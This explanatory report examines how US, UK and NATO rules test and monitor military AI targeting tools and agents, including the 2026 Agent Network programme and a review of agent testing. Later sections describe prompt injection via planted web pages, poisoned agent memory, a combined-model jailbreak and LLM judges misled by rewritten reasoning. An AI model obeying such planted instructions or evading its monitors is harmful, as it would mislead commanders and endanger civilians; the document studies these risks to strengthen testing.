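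The Pentagon and its critics could both be right, because a human can make every final decision and still miss most of the model's errors. Neither the number of approvals nor the share of recommendations rejected shows how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who rejects 5% of targets may have caught every error or rejected only valid targets. Investigators would need to know which recommendations were wrong, what evidence each reviewer had and whether any of it came from outside the system.

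## Official testing rules for military AI

Testing a model before anyone relies on it can catch errors that a reviewer with a minute for each target would miss. The United States and Britain both require such tests. The main American rules, which took effect in late 2024, are internal orders that bind Pentagon staff but are not laws. Since January 2026, a Pentagon board has been able to waive many rules of this kind. Neither country sets a minimum accuracy that every targeting model must reach.

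### Validating models and simulations

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) applies to models, simulations and associated data that support the department's decisions. It requires the armed services and defence agencies to verify and validate a model throughout its life, and to accredit it for a "specific intended use". The organisation that develops, changes or uses the model must provide the resources for this work.

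The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, so a contractor can't give final approval to the realism of its own simulation of Iranian air defences. The DIA also runs the target database that contained the Minab record, but the instruction concerns models and simulations, so it does not require the agency to revalidate each target.

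A validation record must include the validation date, the model's version and known limitations, and the sources and dates of the data. An officer reading it could see, for example, that a simulation relies on photographs from 2019. But the instruction sets no maximum age for data and lets each organisation choose its own criteria for accuracy. It also does not list events, such as the start of a war, that would require a new validation.

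The statement of intended use must describe the type of problem, how people will use the model and the type of output it produces, but it does not have to name a country, opponent or period. An accreditation for "finding rocket launchers in drone video" could therefore seem to cover a war that the people who signed it had not considered.

### Testing AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more specific rules for operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well weapons destroy targets and how well systems survive attack. An operational test agency plans and runs the operational tests. The programme manager, the official responsible for acquiring the system, must make sure the testers can see the training data and the model's technical details.

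The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It can't contain any example from the other three. It must represent the conditions in which the model will be used, and include some examples unlike the training data. This is the closest the American rules come to requiring evidence of how a model would perform in a new war.

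Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate). Testers must also examine whether users can tell when the system is behaving unexpectedly, and whether an enemy could deceive it or corrupt its data. The manual gives no minimum scores for these measures because each programme sets its own requirements.

Before the system enters service, the programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger further testing. The test plan must also explain how staff will monitor the system for changes in its design or environment. Testers must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support ways of returning to an earlier version if the current one fails. These duties are useful, but the programme manager who sets the triggers may be under pressure to deliver on time.

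The AI manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon plans to add them once it has suitable test procedures. A language model that ranks targets can still be subject to the Department of Defense's general rules on operational testing (*DoD Instruction 5000.98*, 2024) and software testing (*DoD Manual 5000.96*, 2024), but not to the AI manual's requirements for independent data and drift detection.

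### What was in force in 2026

The evidence that these rules remain in force is good but indirect. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University showed no replacement for Instruction 5000.98, which the AI manual carries out. A rule issued under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War, still required tests under that instruction in July. The log does not list the AI manual or Instruction 5000.61, but no public notice seems to have cancelled either by the end of the year.

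Much of the more detailed material is only advice. The AI manual makes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for issuing guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI. The officer also sets policy on how programmes should write testable requirements. The manual does not give the officer the power to block a model that fails a test.

Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The first, from February 2025, is about AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense (2025) published the second, about autonomous systems, in September. It recommends continuous testing, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and automatic checks while the system runs. Programme managers do not have to follow either guidebook.

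*GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reported in December that the Pentagon's wider testing policies did not match the best practices of product developers. GAO made 13 recommendations, including bringing testers in earlier, testing in repeated rounds and continuing to collect users' opinions. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

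### Orders to adopt AI faster

Newer policies put more weight on speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) traces them to an executive order on defence purchasing in April 2025 and the government's AI Action Plan that July. In December 2025, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. In January 2026, the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by law. The board could therefore probably waive much of the AI manual, but not the operational and live-fire tests that federal law requires for major weapons programmes.

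The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. This deadline, the shortest, applies mostly to generative models, which the Pentagon's main AI testing manual does not cover.

On 5 June 2026 the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which repeated the one-month deadline and called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not name an office to check this or direct any money to the work.

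The Pentagon had planned to demonstrate its priority AI projects by July, partly to show how they performed in near-operational settings. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed that deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the office that sets the Pentagon's testing policy. The armed services have their own test teams, and the office reviews and approves those teams' plans for programmes on its oversight list.

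On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver good weapons quickly. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the cuts would endanger service members.

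Accounts of the size of the cut differ because some are based on staff and others on authorised civilian posts. The order allowed the office 46 people, down from 94, a cut of 51%. It also reduced the office's 126 authorised civilian posts, some of them vacant, to 30, a cut of 76%. By September 2025, the office had recovered to 45 positions.

GAO examined the effects in the first half of 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or been cancelled, so the 35% drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track purchasing route, and its staff feared that the armed services would use such routes to avoid tests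 required by law.

Staff members also told GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not report a confirmed case of this.

In August 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. The official reason, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), was that adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses. This concern is reasonable, since an enemy who read that a recognition model fails in fog would know when to move. However, the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, and members of Congress use them to decide what to fund. A letter published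 by Senator Warren's office (2026) also complained that the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the staff cuts.

### Britain's rules and NATO's principles

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It binds ministry staff and uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It explicitly covers language models and decision-support software, such as tools that suggest courses of action. It excludes ordinary office software when the risk is low.

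JSP 936 is based on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which an AI system is supposed to work. Developers must define these conditions and test the system across their full range, including at the limits. They must also show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside that range. Once the system is in use, staff must monitor both its performance and its surroundings. If developers retrain it, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones.

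Under these duties, a move to a different war is harder to ignore than under the American rules. If a system is approved for use in a desert on one opponent's vehicles, using it in a forest on another opponent's vehicles falls outside the approved conditions. But this works only if the developers described those conditions narrowly enough. A military could move a system approved for "drone video of military vehicles" from one war to another without anyone noticing a breach.

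Project teams must also assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. AI used in physical attacks needs special attention. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until someone with the right authority has reviewed it.

Some safeguards in JSP 936 are optional. Testers should, where possible, collect test data separately from training data, and an expert should do extra checks on output that supports risky decisions. A covering note describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Projects that can't comply must assess the added risk, and existing systems only have to comply as far as possible.

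In its 2025 report on responsible AI, the Ministry of Defence still called JSP 936 its principal policy for adopting AI safely. The UK Defence Journal reports that every major part of the ministry had appointed a senior officer responsible for compliance. A second part of the policy, which contains guidance on assessing risk, is not public. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook from the Defence AI Centre, which gives developers and suppliers guidance on meeting the policy rather than a separate set of rules.

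| | US Instruction 5000.61 | US Manual 5000.101 | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The organisation that develops, changes or uses the model; the DIA makes the final decision on foreign forces | An operational test agency | Project teams and suppliers, with a separate team to verify machine-learning models |
| Data | Any, with sources and dates recorded | An independent set that developers can't see | Separate sets for training, testing and verification |
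| Measures | Chosen for each use | Accuracy, precision, recall and others | Targets set for the operating conditions |
| What triggers a new test | No specific event | Criteria written by the programme manager | Retraining or a substantial change to the system |
| Covers language models | Not mentioned | No | Yes |

NATO's six principles, adopted in 2021, are much more general. They cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (the ability to control a system and switch it off) and bias reduction. Member states put these political commitments into practice through their own rules, so the principles do not specify a test dataset or a maximum error rate. JSP 936 describes the British principles as closely aligned with NATO's. When Britain published JSP 936, a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give the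 principles more practical force.

### Taking an old classifier to a new war

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on drone video from a desert war to find lorries that carry rocket launchers. The US Army now wants to use it in a wooded farming country, against a different opponent. The table shows how it performs. All the numbers are invented.

| Where the classifier is tested or used | Share of lorries with launchers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
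|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier war | 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| New war | 1% | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Test set from the new war, half of it launchers | 50% | 60% | 4% | 94% |

In the new war, about seven of every eight lorries the classifier flags are ordinary vehicles. Applying Instruction 5000.61 might not reveal this. The instruction could cover the classifier, because it defines a model as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, entity or process. If the army applies the instruction, the accreditation file must show that the data came from the earlier war. But the intended use does not have to name a theatre, so an official could conclude that the old accreditation still applies.

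The instruction would apply more clearly if the army tested the classifier on simulated images of the new opponent's launchers. The DIA would then make the final decision on whether the simulation represented those launchers accurately. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) also requires validation of simulations used in operational tests.

Manual 5000.101 would require better evidence if the army bought the classifier as part of a new surveillance system. The test agency would need an independent dataset that represented the conditions of use, so it should collect images from the new country. However, under the manual, testers are supposed to use existing scenarios, such as those in defence plans. If no plan covers this country, they might choose images of a different forest with different vehicles.

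Measured precision could be misleading even with the right images if launchers are much more common in the test set than on the roads, as in the table's last row. The manual requires the data to be representative but does not explicitly include the base rate of launchers in that requirement.

The rules are weaker if the classifier is already in service when the new war begins. The programme manager would have to order a new test if they had listed "use in a new country" as a trigger for retesting, but might not if they had listed only changes to the software or the camera. Monitoring under the required plan should still detect the new environment, but only after the army has started using the classifier there.

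The manual would still cover the same classifier if the company supplied it as an update to a mapping platform that officers use for decision support, because it defines an AI-enabled system as including any software that partly uses AI. But if the platform were not on the test office's oversight list, that office would not have to approve the test plan. If the platform also used a language model to rank the flagged lorries, the manual would cover the classifier but not the ranking, even though officers would see only the combined result.

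The manual covers systems that the Pentagon has "acquired", so it may also exclude tools that soldiers write themselves. The Department of War's July 2026 rule explicitly includes systems that the military has developed itself, but it concerns a different type of system.

Testing the software does not check the records it displays. The programme manager must plan for input data that could harm the model's performance, but the manual sets no age limit for entries in a target database. A platform could pass every required test and still show an officer a seven-year-old entry that describes a school as a naval facility. The chief digital and AI officer's guidance could recommend checks for outdated entries, but it would not prevent the army from using the platform without them.

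### The cost of slow testing

The argument for speed is that delay can also kill people. If a tool can find rocket launchers before they fire, some of those rockets will kill people while the tool is being tested. Hegseth put this in terms of risk in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also argues that the Pentagon must adopt AI faster than it has in the past to remain competitive.

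Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long a fault would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of working, in which case it saves two lives a month, and a 30% chance of having a serious fault, in which case it costs ten lives a month until someone notices. On average,

cost of each month of testing = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 lives

cost of each month with an unnoticed fault = 0.3 × 10 = 3 lives

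A six-month test that always finds the fault leads to 8.4 deaths, so it is worth doing only if the fault would otherwise last more than 2.8 months. A one-month test is worth doing if the fault would otherwise last more than two weeks.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why the answer differs between systems. An interceptor's crew knows at once when it misses a missile, so fielding it early and fixing it later may save lives. But if a classifier misidentifies a lorry and an aircraft destroys it, the error may go unnoticed because nobody examines the wreck. The argument for testing first is therefore stronger for targeting software than for many weapons.

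Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon needed to remove many of the old barriers, but they argue that a rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because soldiers stop using a tool if they don't know when it will fail. They cite a benchmark in which advanced language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better than the older ones tested, but the range shows how widely reliability can vary between models that all seem fluent.

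JSP 936 allows developers to argue that an AI system is acceptable if its risks are no greater than those of the people or software it replaces. This standard would favour fast adoption of a tool clearly better than current practice, but someone would first have to measure how often current practice goes wrong.

Some tests can also be shorter. Before its reports went offline, DOT&E described using automated tools to collect test data faster without lowering standards. A few hundred labelled images of the new opponent's launchers would be enough to reveal the classifier's lower detection rate, but measuring false alarms takes longer. If the classifier flagged none of 300 ordinary lorries, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a region with 100,000 lorries.

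## Proposals for validation that continues after fielding

Under the American testing rules, a system in service usually keeps its approval until it meets a condition for retesting that its programme manager wrote in advance. Some researchers propose instead that test results for the software and the people who use it should expire, like a target record with an expiry date, and that the system should lose its approval unless someone renews the evidence.

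### CSET's recommendations to commanders

In their 2025 brief for CSET, Probasco and her co-authors made five recommendations to commanders who use decision-support systems. The first, which addresses distribution shift, is to authorise a system only for a stated time, place and context. If such a limit had applied to Maven's models in 2022, someone would have had to decide whether to use software trained on desert data in snow before it failed there. In an earlier version, Probasco and colleagues also said that commanders should be able to reverse a deployment, and compared this to how commanders already tighten or relax rules of engagement.

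The second recommendation is to train and qualify operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. This addresses automation bias and misunderstandings about what the software does. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. An examiner could expose that belief by putting an outdated record into an exercise and seeing whether anyone checks for it.

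Third, CSET wants units to be certified repeatedly, because a unit can become less safe even if its software stays the same. Trained staff leave, or a commander demands more targets and reviewers have less time for each. The 2024 version cites Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly relied on far more automatically after October 2023. A certificate from that September would have described a procedure that officers no longer followed. Assessments should be "frequent if not continuous", and units should log how they use a system and share the results with data scientists and testers.

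The fourth proposal is to appoint a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who already handle weapons safety. This addresses the problem of warnings that never reach anyone who can act on them. The officer would teach colleagues about a system's limits and report mishaps to a higher authority. But an officer who reports to the unit's own commander may find it hard to stop a system that the commander depends on.

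The last recommendation is to record incidents and harms so that units can learn from each other's mistakes. CNN's sources said that errors like the false report about a Chinese ship had happened before. Probasco and her co-authors also think that if such reporting were normal, a government could more easily explain to a rival that an apparently aggressive act was a software failure.

All five concern people and organisations, which the 2024 version calls the last line of defence. None of the five specifies how much a system's performance must change before it loses its certificate.

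### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

That question is harder for AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal through a series of steps. An agent usually consists of a language model, a memory, a set of tools and a program that controls when each is used. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far current tests can support confidence in agents that help commanders direct their forces.

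They start from the assurance case, a structured justification for trusting a system. It has three parts, which an invented classifier can illustrate:

- The claim is that the classifier finds at least 90% of rocket launchers on the roads of one province.
- The evidence is a test on 1,000 labelled images, in which it found 93%.
- The argument is that the images resemble those roads in season, camera and type of vehicle, and that the army will use the same version of the software.

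If the army changes cameras, the 93% still correctly describes the test, but the argument connecting that evidence to the claim fails. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for agents. A developer can complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting how the agent will behave in service.

To reach this conclusion, they screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test and grouped the results into eight assumptions.

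| Assumption behind established tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it runs |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent selects which sources to query |
| The connected databases and tools stay the same | New tools and other agents can join after approval |
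| Repeated trials are independent | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent may reorder its priorities |
| Tested parts behave the same way when combined | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| A person can supervise the system | Speed, opacity and delegation leave less time to intervene |

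Testers often save effort by testing one example from each class of similar cases, which relies on the first assumption. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack, moving the unit that screens it. A tester might put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and examine only the harmless one.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern about combined systems. Richard and colleagues cite a test in which each of two models, attacked alone, complied with a malicious user less than 3% of the time, but the user got unsafe output 43% of the time by using both together. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the result does not give a failure rate for a military system.

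The review's evidence base is narrower than its 240 practices may suggest. The researchers inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents are built and did not test any agent. They interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they selected through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps.

### Agent Network and the system that was tested

The Pentagon announced a system of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a company whose software coordinates agents. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists "predictive targeting" among the planned uses. The Pentagon says that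 Agent Network will not select or strike targets on its own, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding.

The announcement doesn't explain how the agents choose their sources or whether they keep a memory, but many agents choose their own sources and keep a memory. Suppose testers approve an agent that checks satellite images before it reports that a depot is active. In service, clouds cover the depot for a week, so the agent uses intercepted radio messages instead and stores a note that radio traffic is enough to show activity there. It keeps following the note after the sky clears. If the opponent then empties the depot but leaves a transmitter running, the agent will wrongly report that the depot is active.

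The agent now reports an empty depot as active, although nobody has changed its software. The configuration record still matches the approved version, so a rule that requires retesting after a declared change would not apply. The note is a stale record, but the agent wrote it, and perhaps no analyst knows it exists. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem at a change of watch, when the incoming officer inherits observations and the agent's inferences but cannot tell them apart.

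Choosing sources also gives the agent some influence over the commander's decision. A commander who picks from three options may never learn of a fourth that depended on a source the agent did not consult.

Pentagon policy could widen the gap between the tested system and the one in use. In its strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) orders the armed services to catalogue their data and system interfaces at every level of classification, which could give agents more sources to query. The strategy's 30-day deadline for adopting new AI models could quickly make test results out of date. If a new model replaces the old one halfway through a six-week test, the results will describe a system already leaving service. Staff can at least see a change of model and order a new test, but they may not notice a change in an agent's memory.

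The number of agents is another difficulty. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many offices were beginning to deploy agents and that staff could build their own (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

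### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Users trust the agent only in a stated role and setting | Tests that sample the stated conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks right | Review of each step |
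| Software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen | Tests of whether it blocks forbidden actions |
| Testers can separate a real change from normal variation | Repeated runs of the same task |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories |
| Authorised corrections reach everything that depends on an error in time | Tracing and repairing copies of the error |
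| Testers can measure and explain how a group of agents differs from its members | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents |
| They can observe how the agents pass information to each other | Deliberately distorted messages |
| They can trace an error to its origin and follow its spread | Planted errors |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Monitoring before and after fielding |

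The claim about bad plans matters because an agent can reach a correct answer by accident. If it reads the file for the wrong depot and both depots happen to be active, it will pass a test that scores only the answer. The same mistake could lead to an attack on the wrong building the next day.

Checking every step takes a lot of work, so some developers use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task. When researchers in another study rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, the judges' false positives rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to picking out cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

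The claim about a stated role comes from driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A battlefield is much harder to specify, since the opponent can create conditions that nobody listed. Errors are also harder to correct with agents than with a database, because an analyst may fix a wrong entry for a school while copies of the old description remain in one agent's memory and another's summary.

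These claims concern what testers can measure. The official who approves the system must still decide whether the measured risk is acceptable.

### Monitoring a system in use

Some of the evidence can come only from using a system in the field, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding it as a decision that officials must keep making. Their suggestions fit into a five-step routine.

To set a baseline, testers first run the system many times on the same tasks with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record its steps as well as its answers. If the number of correct answers varies between 86 and 94 out of 100, a later result of 88 does not indicate a change.

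Staff then watch the system's inputs and outputs. For a recognition model, the inputs might show more snow or a new camera angle. For an agent, staff can also track how often it uses each source. One method that Richard and colleagues cite measures changes in tool use with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ:

divergence = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

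Here *pᵢ* is the share of queries that went to source *i* during the baseline, *qᵢ* is the share now, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares haven't changed and 1 if the two periods have no source in common. Suppose an agent sent 60% of its queries to satellite images, 30% to radio intercepts and 10% to an old database, and now sends 30%, 30% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.11. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because the agent may have had a good reason to stop using images on cloudy days.

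The third step is therefore to have someone check a random sample of cases against independent evidence. The sample should include unflagged cases to reveal misses, but misses may be rare. If one unflagged site in 1,000 is a missed target, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sites has a 37% chance of containing no missed targets.

Next, officials set a trigger, which is a result that requires action. They need to choose it before the results arrive and name the person who must act, because a commander in the middle of a campaign will have reasons to dismiss a month of poor results.

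The last step is to restrict, retrain or withdraw the system. Staff might restrict it to one region or require a second source for each recommendation while they look for the cause. Retraining can help a model whose training data included no snow, but it won't necessarily remove a false note from an agent's memory. If the cause is unknown and an error could kill civilians, withdrawing the system is safer.

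Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a "frozen twin", a copy of the system exactly as testers approved it. Staff would periodically run a sample of live inputs through the twin and compare its behaviour with that of the system in use. The twin also provides a fixed reference for detecting slow decline. If software recalculates its baseline every month, an error rate that rises by one percentage point a month may never set off an alarm, because each month looks much like the last.

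Other industries already have ways to renew approval. Nuclear power stations undergo periodic safety reviews, and US medical device regulators can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. Similar advance approval could let developers make minor updates to a military agent without repeating every test, but someone would have to show that the updates stay within the agreed limits.

The US Army already does part of this with AI agents that work on its computer networks. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said that staff at Army Cyber Command check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents when necessary and gradually let them do more alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a person remains in the loop for everything the agents do. The precedent is useful, though an army can inspect its own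 network much more easily than a building in enemy territory.

### What a sample of 100 can detect

Suppose analysts check 100 of a system's recommendations each month and find ten errors in the first month. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from roughly 5% to 18%. The next month they find 14 errors, which gives an interval of about 8% to 22%. The true error rate may have risen by several points or not changed.

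To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 14%, analysts would need to check about 1,000 cases in each period. At two hours per case, that is 2,000 hours of work per period instead of 200.

A trigger makes the compromise explicit. In this example, officials restrict the system whenever a month's sample of 100 contains 16 or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance that the month's sample reaches the trigger |
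|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 4% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 87% |

Even if the error rate did not change, the trigger would restrict the system by mistake about once every two years. If the rate doubled, officials would probably know within a month. If it rose to 15%, they would take more than two months on average to find out, and a system that makes 1,000 recommendations a month would produce over 100 extra errors in that time.

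A lower trigger would catch smaller rises but cause more needless interruptions. Analysts can also concentrate their checks where an error would do the most harm, such as on buildings in towns, but they would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

### Missing facts, secrecy and cost

These calculations assume that someone can establish the right answer, which is often impossible after a strike. The building may be rubble, and the people who could explain its use may be dead or out of reach. For cases without ground truth, Richard and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of runs, such as one with a new function and one without it, though they acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. If both runs rely on the same false record, both will give the same wrong answer, a weakness the frozen twin shares.

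Checking a random sample of targets before the attack works better for fixed sites, because the building is still standing and an analyst who finds an error can stop the strike. It works less well for a missile launcher that may leave in ten minutes. Monitoring would therefore be weakest for targets that appear suddenly, which already get the least review.

Secrecy limits who can examine the results. Published error rates could help an opponent, and publishing the trigger for withdrawing a system could reveal how much deception would set it off. But if only the unit that uses the system sees its results, other units will repeat the same mistakes. Probasco and her co-authors accept that commanders will want to keep incident reports inside official channels, but ask them to consider publishing at least some. Officials could share detailed results with cleared testers outside the unit and release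 the number and general type of incidents to the public. Secrecy also limits the review by Richard and colleagues, who do not resolve the problem.

Two hundred hours a month is a modest amount of work for software that helps to choose hundreds of targets, but few offices will spend that long on each small agent an employee builds. The narrower claims reduce this work, because an agent that can only summarise weather reports needs far less checking than one that ranks buildings for attack. Software that blocks forbidden actions can also save labour, although an interviewee told Richard and colleagues that developers must trade off its speed, accuracy and cost.

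### An opponent who adapts between checks

If analysts run all 100 of a month's checks on the first and an opponent changes tactics on the second, the system may give wrong answers for four weeks before the next checks. Spreading the checks evenly over the month would help, but only about 25 of them would fall in the first week after the change.

Automatic monitoring is faster, but it can miss concept drift. When the meaning of a familiar sign changes, an agent can still query the same sources in the same order as before. Its behaviour then matches the baseline and triggers no alarm, and the frozen twin would make the same mistake.

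An opponent can also target the agent directly. A language model may mistake text in a retrieved document for an instruction, so someone could plant a web page containing an instruction to ignore a certain site. If the agent saves that instruction, it may keep following it after the page is gone. Richard and colleagues recommend planting harmful entries in an agent's memory during tests and tracking how they affect its later plans. These tests can expose known weaknesses before an opponent uses them, but they cover only the attacks that testers think of.

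### What the 2026 paper leaves unassessed

The largest omission is human supervision. Richard and colleagues list it among the eight weakened assumptions, but none of their ten claims covers whether an operator can supervise an agent effectively. Testing this would require experiments with people, which their collection of testing practices did not include. It also depends on the baseline, because judging whether an officer trusts an agent too much requires knowing how often the agent is wrong.

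A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that officers have become less careful, so the authors recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. Planting known errors among the agent's recommendations would show more directly how many the officers catch.

The paper also does not establish how large a change should trigger new tests, a return to an earlier version or permanent withdrawal. Many of the methods it recommends come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command and control. An armed force that adopted the routine now would have to set its first thresholds by judgement and revise them as it learned which alarms were real.
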